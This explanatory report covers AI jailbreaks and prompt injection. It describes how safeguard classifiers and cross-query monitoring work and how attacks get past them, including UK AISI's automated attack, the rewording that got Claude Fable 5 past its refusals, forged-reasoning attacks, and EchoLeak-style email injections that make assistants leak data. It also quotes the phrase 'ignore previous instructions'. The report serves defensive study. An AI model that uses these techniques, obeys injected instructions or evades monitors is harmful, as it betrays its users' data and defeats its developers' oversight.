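Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter, ready within about two weeks, that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99 percent figure applies to the reported technique, so it gives little idea of how well the filter would block a different one. Fixing known attacks is still worthwhile, as the recycled DeepSeek jailbreak shows.

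### Constitutional Classifiers

A safeguard classifier flags or blocks harmful exchanges, so an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the main model's refusals. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built two, one that reads the user's message and one that reads the reply. They mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden requests in a domain. Someone without expertise who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten would not be enough.

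The team began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote example questions and answers for both allowed and forbidden content. The team translated and paraphrased the examples, wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent new attacks. The resulting data covers areas that ordinary safety training misses. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates the data again.

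The output classifier has to work while the chatbot is still writing, because users see each word as it appears. After each token $k$ it computes a score $z_k$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability that the whole reply will be harmful. If the probability passes a threshold, the reply stops. One high score is enough to stop it, so the highest score so far matters most. Training on that maximum from the beginning is unstable, because only one token in each reply affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture,

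$$p_k = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_k) + \omega \max_{j \le k} \sigma(z_j),$$

and raised $\omega$ from 0 to 1 during training.

Anthropic tested a prototype safeguard by inviting 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The best participant got six answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's.

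Many of the most successful attacks exploited the way replies were graded. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long replies that contained enough of the expected terms. None of the successful attacks used well-known universal jailbreaks such as many-shot. One reported attack seemed to succeed on every question, but only because a software error let the chatbot send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

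The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a real product. Its resistance to attack is also weak evidence that a system that refuses less would be as robust.

For a second system, the team wrote more rules about harmless content, generated more varied data, and used a smaller model for the classifiers. This time the constitution covered only chemical weapons. Against 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the training data, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 percent to below 5 percent. They refused an extra 0.38 percent of production traffic, measured on 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7 percent more computation. Refusals rose more on harmless chemistry questions. The team tested this system only with automated attacks, which are an easier test than a person who adapts to the classifiers.

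### Exchange classifiers and activation probes

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later found two ways around the paired classifiers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a long harmless text, such as a program, and have the model reassemble them. Or they could have the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the reply. An exchange classifier addresses both by checking the reply together with the preceding conversation.

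Four systems were compared by paying people to attack them. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Costs in the table are relative to the paired classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
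|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The drop from 13 vulnerabilities to 2 overstates the improvement, because the exchange classifier faced a third as many queries. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five. Other evidence also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the paired classifiers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, while only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours.

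The cascade reduces cost by having a small classifier read every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can tolerate many false alarms because they only trigger a second check. It costs a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10 percent of traffic, so the total is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the cost of running the large classifier on everything. Newer models and better software accounted for the rest of the saving.

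No participant in the paid programme found an attack on this cascade that got the model to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty tests only what its participants can do for the money and time on offer, so a better-equipped attacker may still succeed where they failed.

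The final version replaces the small classifier with an activation probe. The chatbot already computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. By the paper's estimate for one open model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

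Two changes in training made the probe much better. Averaging its scores over 16 tokens stops a single odd word from triggering it. The loss also gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to flag every harmless opening that sometimes leads to a harmful reply.

The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. This helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probe combined with a small classifier did better than two classifiers combined, even though the two classifiers cost more to run.

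Anthropic ran the final system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, participants found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The large reduction in compute is the best-supported result. It is uncertain whether the system is more robust than the earlier cascade. At the earlier cascade's rate, red-teamers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and they would find one or none about half the time. The final probe design was not the main reason refusals fell from the first paper's 0.38 percent, since a rebuilt version of the paired classifiers refused only 0.073 percent.

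### An automated attack and monitoring across queries

In February 2026, UK AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack that gets past classifiers of this kind. The attacker learns only whether each query was blocked, like an attacker who sees only the label from an image classifier. The paper reports that the attack succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. People had earlier spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and found only one fully successful attack. UK AISI withheld some details of the method and all the attack text.

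The attack on Anthropic's system took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. It produced text that also worked on harmful questions the search had not used, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the bounty's definition of a universal jailbreak. UK AISI graded the answers for specific technical details, and the average score rose from 0 to 25.5 percent, and to 68 percent with basic improvements to the prompts. To get past the chatbot's own refusals, the testers used a simple human-written jailbreak, a type they describe as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

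The attack took months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. It also triggered many flags, but the companies had agreed not to ban the testers' accounts. They would probably have banned an ordinary account before the attack was finished.

For this reason UK AISI recommends monitoring across queries. Even a good classifier gives the attacker a little information each time if it judges every exchange separately. A monitor that counts flags can respond when they accumulate. If a classifier flags 0.05 percent of ordinary queries, a typical user who sends 1,000 of them has about a 50 percent chance or less of being flagged at all. An account with 100 flags in 1,000 queries is almost certainly doing something unusual. But false alarms are concentrated in certain subjects, so the account may belong to a chemistry teacher,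 and a person should review it before banning it.

Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, as they did against early detectors for image attacks, so the monitor also has to search for similar messages across accounts. Searching across accounts is also one of the few ways to catch decomposition, because no single question looks harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added measures against UK AISI's attack. Anthropic also lists access controls, safety training and later review of stored traffic among Fable 5's safeguards.

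### How well current models hold up

The best safeguards have become much harder to break. For some types of request, UK AISI found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. UK AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Protection also differs by subject because companies concentrate on a few kinds of misuse, as *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, explains. It may be easy to get toxic language from a model that resists weapons questions.

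The gap between companies is larger still. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, describes a test of four models in July 2026. The testers split known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts. They estimated what it would cost to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all domains and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was under $300. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

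These prices apply only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools. UK AISI's $330 figure shows that a better method can make a well-defended system cheap to attack, once someone has done the research and found a way to avoid bans. The ranking of the four models is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts.

Anthropic's own testing of Fable 5 gave a similar result. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. The success of a narrow jailbreak doesn't establish how much harm it allows.

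### Models with public weights

Classifiers and monitoring protect a model only while its developer runs the service. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards. That leaves only the safeguards inside the model, such as refusal training and circuit breakers, and anyone with the weights can change those too.

The usual method is fine-tuning, a little more training on selected examples. It can teach a model to comply, just as earlier training taught it to refuse. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI reported that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of a DeepSeek R1 model with public weights. It also worked on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which customers could fine-tune without seeing the weights. FAR.AI had earlier found that larger and more capable models can be more vulnerable to some of these attacks. A company that sells fine-tuning can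 at least screen the training examples and keep its classifiers running on the finished model.

A developer also can't fix weights that people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues point out that a jailbreak, once public, will work on those copies indefinitely. DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service, but that wouldn't affect people who run the model on their own computers. The developer's remaining option is to act before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that attackers can extract less from the model. A realistic test of a model with downloadable weights should therefore assume that the attacker has already removed its refusals.

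## How serious is a given jailbreak?

UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so knowing that someone has jailbroken a model is not enough to judge the danger. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that one attempt gets past the chemical weapons safeguards at 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates don't measure how much harm a successful attempt could do, since the attacker might receive a dangerous procedure or a paragraph from a textbook.

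### Breadth and depth

A jailbreak may work on one prompt, on many prompts in a domain, or across unrelated domains. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives "Do Anything Now", a text written for the first version of ChatGPT, as an example of the broadest kind. Users could add it to almost any forbidden request, whether about hacking, weapons or sex.

Testers define "universal" differently. Anthropic's first public bounty required answers to all ten questions, while FAR.AI requires answers to more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. By FAR.AI's standard, Grok 4.5 had 448 distinct universal jailbreaks and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 249, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI's testers tried 1,000 random combinations of more than 60 published techniques and 500 expert-guided ones. The guided attacks produced 385 of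 Grok's jailbreaks and were far more likely to work in three or more domains. Grok's higher count doesn't by itself make it more dangerous than Gemini, since an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak.

CNAS also asks about depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, throughout a conversation, or during an AI agent's long tasks. A cyberattack usually takes many steps, so a jailbreak that fails after the first answer is much less useful.

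### Effort and reuse

The most common measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find is the number of hours experts need to find it. CNAS reports that in April 2026 UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. For Claude Fable 5, UK AISI took hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to agentic tasks. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so this one was presumably narrower.

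These hours are for specialists with practice and good tools, and a beginner might take far longer or never succeed. They are more useful for comparing models that the same team tested, as with UK AISI's fortyfold rise in effort for some types of request. UK AISI also found only a weak link between a model's general capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, so the work a developer puts into safeguards probably matters more than capability.

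The effort needed to find a jailbreak may differ greatly from the effort needed to use it. UK AISI's automated attack on classifiers took months of research, while anyone could copy the old DeepSeek jailbreak from social media. A prompt that works only by luck, as most of the Best-of-N prompts did, is of little use to other attackers.

### What the model can still do

A jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still leave the attacker with a worse model. One disguise cut Claude Opus 4's science score from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent, and another cut it to 49 percent. If each question had four possible answers, as is common in such tests, guessing would score 25 percent, and the first disguise would have removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

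The loss of accuracy matters more for tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has five steps, the model gets each one right as often as it answered the science questions, and nobody corrects its mistakes. It would complete the task 22 percent of the time without a disguise, 3 percent with the milder disguise and 0.4 percent with the stronger one. A skilled attacker could catch some of the errors, but that attacker also needs the model less. For this reason Anthropic lowers its severity score for a jailbreak if an expert has to pick the correct outputs from among many wrong ones.

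### What the answers add

The last thing to measure is how much further the jailbreak takes an attacker than existing tools do, which is often called uplift. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

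Uplift is usually the hardest of these criteria to measure, because the tester has to know what other models and tools can do. It was also the main point of dispute when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5.

### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong cybersecurity safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

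Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

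The government's explanations were brief. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to CNAS, the administration described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, and accused the company of dismissing the report as isolated.

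Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, called the technique a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed showed Fable 5 finding a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when they asked it to repair the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris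 considered this ordinary defensive work and argued that no developer could block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

The technique was a jailbreak in the usual sense, since Fable 5 refused one request but granted a reworded version of it, though that does not make it a serious one. According to Anthropic's later account, Fable 5 also wrote code in one case showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This is the best evidence for the government's concern, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block.

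Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit. This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the test used vulnerabilities that other models could easily find, and the same rewording might still have let Fable 5 find ones that no other model could. Anthropic concluded that the report had exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, though it was assessing its own product.

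The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove reports. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique over 99 percent of the time by Anthropic's measurement. Anthropic also said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

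Anthropic did not say how many extra false alarms this classifier causes during coding. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. Moussouris was therefore too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the behaviour, but she was right that blocking it would have drawbacks for defenders.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, running from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. The Forum's framework borrows the general approach of CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities.

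Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two in the table measure severity, and the other two measure how likely someone is to find and use the jailbreak. The last column gives estimated scores for the Fable 5 case, based on public facts.

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Fable 5 case |
|---|---|---|---|
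| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Close to the model without safeguards | 0, on Anthropic's tests |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works unchanged in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 1 or 2 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continuous steering by an expert | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort | 1 or 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 3 after publication |

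The scope score is above 0 because the rewording worked on several pieces of code, and below 3 because all the work concerned vulnerabilities in code. The deployment score is in the middle because the request was simple but the test scripts took manual work. Within days, Fortune (2026) and other outlets published the wording, which made the technique easy to look up.

The four scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets the minimum and maximum rating. With a capability gain of 0, the Fable 5 case would stay at the bottom of the scale however easy the jailbreak was to find or use. The Forum does not consider such cases harmless, but leaves them to a platform's ordinary policies and standard security ratings. If the technique had worked on vulnerabilities that only Mythos-level models can find, the capability gain would have been higher and the other scores would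 have raised the rating. As far as is publicly known, Amazon's report did not include that test.

Under Anthropic's draft, scoring also stops when the capability gain is zero. Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum that reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it for a narrow jailbreak that reveals a single devastating flaw in widely used software, or for a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon.

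### What the framework leaves out

The framework covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks, so it cannot rate one that gives help with a chemical weapon. Its four criteria also leave out what the model is connected to. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's skills could still be serious in a company's assistant that can read customer records.

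The moving baseline can also hide a weakness that many companies' models share. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak for flooding a website with traffic, which adds little because attackers can already buy that service or use models with fewer safeguards. If the baseline includes other companies' poorly protected models, then each easily jailbroken model lowers the score for jailbreaks of the rest. By contrast, *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a score from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, rates a technique higher if it works on more companies' models. It also counts how many subjects the technique works on and how faithful the output is to the request. In its worked example, a technique scores 6.95 out of 10 for affecting three of five companies and seven of ten models, working on two of three subjects and producing output with 80 percent fidelity. But the formula has no term for uplift,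 so a technique that produces only textbook material could get a high score.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on two decades of experience with software vulnerability scores to assess Anthropic's draft. CVSS's basic score rates how bad a vulnerability could be, but security teams found it a poor guide to which ones attackers would use. So they added a second score, EPSS, which estimates the chance of exploitation from data on real attacks. The Forum's framework includes two likelihood scores, but they depend on judgement because no comparable public record exists of jailbreaks that criminals have used.

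Critics also object to who does the scoring. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor but was wary of Anthropic setting rules for its competitors. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* draws on experience at FAR.AI to complain that developers dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. A common scale would let developers and the people who report jailbreaks argue in the same terms, but developers would still have a financial interest in low scores.

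The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from several companies before deciding on a response. In June, the government restricted Fable 5 within about a day of Amazon's call, and Anthropic published its comparison with other models more than two weeks later.

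## Why is prompt injection hard to prevent?

Banning accounts helps against jailbreaks but does little against prompt injection, because the attack arrives through the victim's account. An honest user's ordinary request usually triggers it.

### How an email becomes an action

Suppose an assistant has tools to search a mailbox, open a message and send a message. Its user types, "Summarise my unread email and answer anything urgent." The program that runs the assistant combines the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request into one text and gives it to the model.

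The model can only produce more text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a short structured passage with the tool's name and inputs. The program recognises the call, runs the tool with the user's login, adds the result to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a reply for the user.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize their unread messages, and one message, from a stranger, contains a paragraph addressed to the assistant. The paragraph claims that the summary can't be finished until the latest bank statement is sent to an outside address. The program puts this message in the same text as the user's request. The model might then write one call to search for the statement and another to send it. Both look like calls the user might want, and the program has no record of which sentences led to them, so it runs them. The user may see only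 a normal summary.

Developers try to prevent prompt injection with role markers, which are special tokens that label each part of the text as the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning, its reply or a tool's output. Training is supposed to teach the model to use tool output as information and never follow instructions in it. But the model processes the markers like any other tokens and predicts its next token from the whole text. No separate mechanism checks a sentence's label before the model acts on it.

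### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role markers affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five markers and trained probes to tell from the activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the text was identical in every case, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

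They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. On average, the probe gave passages of the model's reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83 percent without any markers, and 85 percent when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text. The label made almost no difference because the style of the writing determined the result.

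For the email assistant, the dangerous case is tool output that contains text written in a user's style. Ye and colleagues tested this on four models with 200 real conversations. Even when the marker labelled the text as tool output, the probes gave it a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text.

To find out whether this affects behaviour, they wrote fake reasoning in the style of the target model, concluding that a harmful request was allowed, and put it in a user's message. Six OpenAI models had each answered at most 4 percent of 313 harmful requests, even with standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini answered more than 80 percent, and the three GPT-5 models answered between 17 and 52 percent. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked on 60 percent of requests, almost as many as the 63 percent for plausible ones.

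Next, another model rewrote each forgery to keep the argument but remove the phrasing typical of the target's reasoning. The attack's success rate fell from 61 percent of requests to 10 percent. Even if the rewriting otherwise made the text less persuasive, that is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones.

In that experiment the user was the attacker. Ye and colleagues tested prompt injection separately by asking an agent to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. They placed the same command in 212 templates, some of which claimed that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group where the command scored least like user text on the probe, and 70 percent in the group where it scored most like user text.

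This evidence is weaker than that from the rewriting experiment, because a template that raises the probe's score may also make the command more convincing for other reasons. Still, the score predicted success among templates that made the same claim about who was speaking. The probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may differ, although forged reasoning worked on GPT-5 too.

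Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks rather than by tracking where text came from. If so, a model may ignore an email asking for passwords but obey an injection unlike any in its training. Training it to be more suspicious can also make it refuse legitimate requests, since users sometimes have good reasons to ask for a file upload.

### The comparison with SQL injection

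Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a form field, such as the one for a customer's name, and a badly written program pastes it into the command it sends. Prompt injection also starts with a program that pastes untrusted text next to trusted instructions.

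SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank where the customer's name goes, and sends the name separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the blank, so no name can add a command.

Language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database handles instructions and data differently, while a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

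The comparison also fails because SQL has a fixed grammar, while a plain-language instruction can be worded in endless ways. A filter that bans phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" will miss most of them.

Another difference is that a customer's name never needs to change what a database does, but an assistant that answers urgent email has to let the emails influence what it does next. If the user's manager emails to ask for the sales figures, the message is both data and a reasonable instruction. Even a model that always knew who wrote each sentence would have to judge which of the sender's requests the user wants it to carry out.

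David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone with less authority. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

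### EchoLeak

The best-documented incident in a deployed product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Aim Labs (2025), the security team that discovered and demonstrated the flaw, knew of no affected customers. An attacker only had to send one email to an employee, who didn't have to click on anything.

The email's instructions for Copilot were worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection detector. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that when the employee later asked Copilot a business question, it retrieved the attacker's email along with the relevant files and followed the instructions. Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image on the attacker's server, so loading the image sent the data to the attacker.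 Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack also got around a Microsoft safeguard that removes outside links from answers.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft also restricted where the browser could load images from. This blocked one way to leak data, but a malicious email could still influence Copilot.

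In December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three more flaws of the same kind, which they call ReLeak. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot refused a direct command in an email but followed the same command when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. The browser no longer loaded the attacker's images, so the researchers found other ways to send data out. Two used Microsoft services that visit outside addresses automatically, and the third used Copilot's tool for running code. Microsoft fixed all three flaws between mid-September and mid-November 2026, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had used them in a real attack.

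Criminals are trying prompt injection too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. Each email carried a malicious attachment for the recipient and hidden text meant to make their AI assistant summarise the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how common such emails are.

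### Defences that make an injection less likely to work

The simplest defence is to mark untrusted text. The program might put an email between special tags, insert an unusual character between all its words, or encode it, and tell the model never to obey text in that form. Researchers call the stronger versions spotlighting. Marking every word helps more than tagging the start and end, because an attacker can write a fake closing tag and make the rest of the email appear to be outside the tags. Encoding makes the boundary clearest, but the model may understand the email less well. David C accepts that marking makes attacks harder. Marking still relies on the model giving more weight to the mark than to the wording, and Ye and colleagues found that models often fail to do this with role markers.

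Another simple defence, called sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that an injected command is no longer the last instruction before the model writes. This works best when the injection clearly conflicts with the request. It does little against a message like the one in ReLeak, which presents the attacker's command as a step needed to complete the user's task.

Developers can also train the model to treat sources differently. In instruction hierarchy training, the model trains on examples in which a tool's output conflicts with instructions from the user or developer, and learns to follow the source with more authority. Structured queries (StruQ) reserve certain tokens to mark the boundary between instructions and data. The program deletes those tokens from incoming text so that an attacker can't forge the boundary, and the developer trains the model to follow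 only the instructions before it. A later method, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same injected input and rewards it for preferring the answer that ignores the injection.

These methods stop attackers from forging the markers, but not from imitating the style of the text that belongs between them. Models trained to separate roles can also learn the wrong cue, and Ye and colleagues cite research in which they learned to rely on where text appeared in the prompt. Other researchers add a signal to every token's vector that indicates its role, so that the model doesn't have to rely on a marker thousands of words earlier.

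A detector is a separate classifier that checks text for injections before the main model reads it. Like the jailbreak classifiers described earlier, it can raise false alarms. Email is harder to screen because many legitimate messages contain instructions from outsiders, such as "Please send the form by Friday." The wording of the EchoLeak attack exploited this difficulty.

A detector must also catch an injection before the assistant acts on it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test of Manus, an AI agent connected to Gmail. Manus's safeguards recognised an ordinary injection, but when researchers at Salt Labs disguised a harmless program in an unusual encoding, Manus decoded and ran it, and warned the user only afterwards. The flaw has since been fixed.

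Some programs check an email before the assistant acts on it by giving it to a model with an instruction to output a secret, random code word and ignore everything else. If the code word is missing from the reply, something in the email probably took control of the model, and the program discards the email. DataSentinel, a defence of this type, trains the checking model to be unusually easy to hijack, so that it reacts to weak injections. An attacker can get around the check by writing an email that lets the checking model output the code word but still diverts the assistant.

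Other checks run the agent twice. In MELON, the second run receives the same emails, but the program replaces the user's request with a neutral task. If both runs produce the same tool call, such as sending a bank statement to an outside address, the emails probably caused the call, so the program blocks it. This roughly doubles the computation, and an attacker can evade the check by wording the injection to take effect only when the user's real request is present.

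Each of these defences lowers the success rate of attacks that weren't designed to get around it, but Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, including examples of every type above, by adapting their attacks to them.

### Attack success rates for current models

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now often include figures on prompt injection. The following figures are from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. They show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the Frontier Hazard Tracker.

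| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8 |

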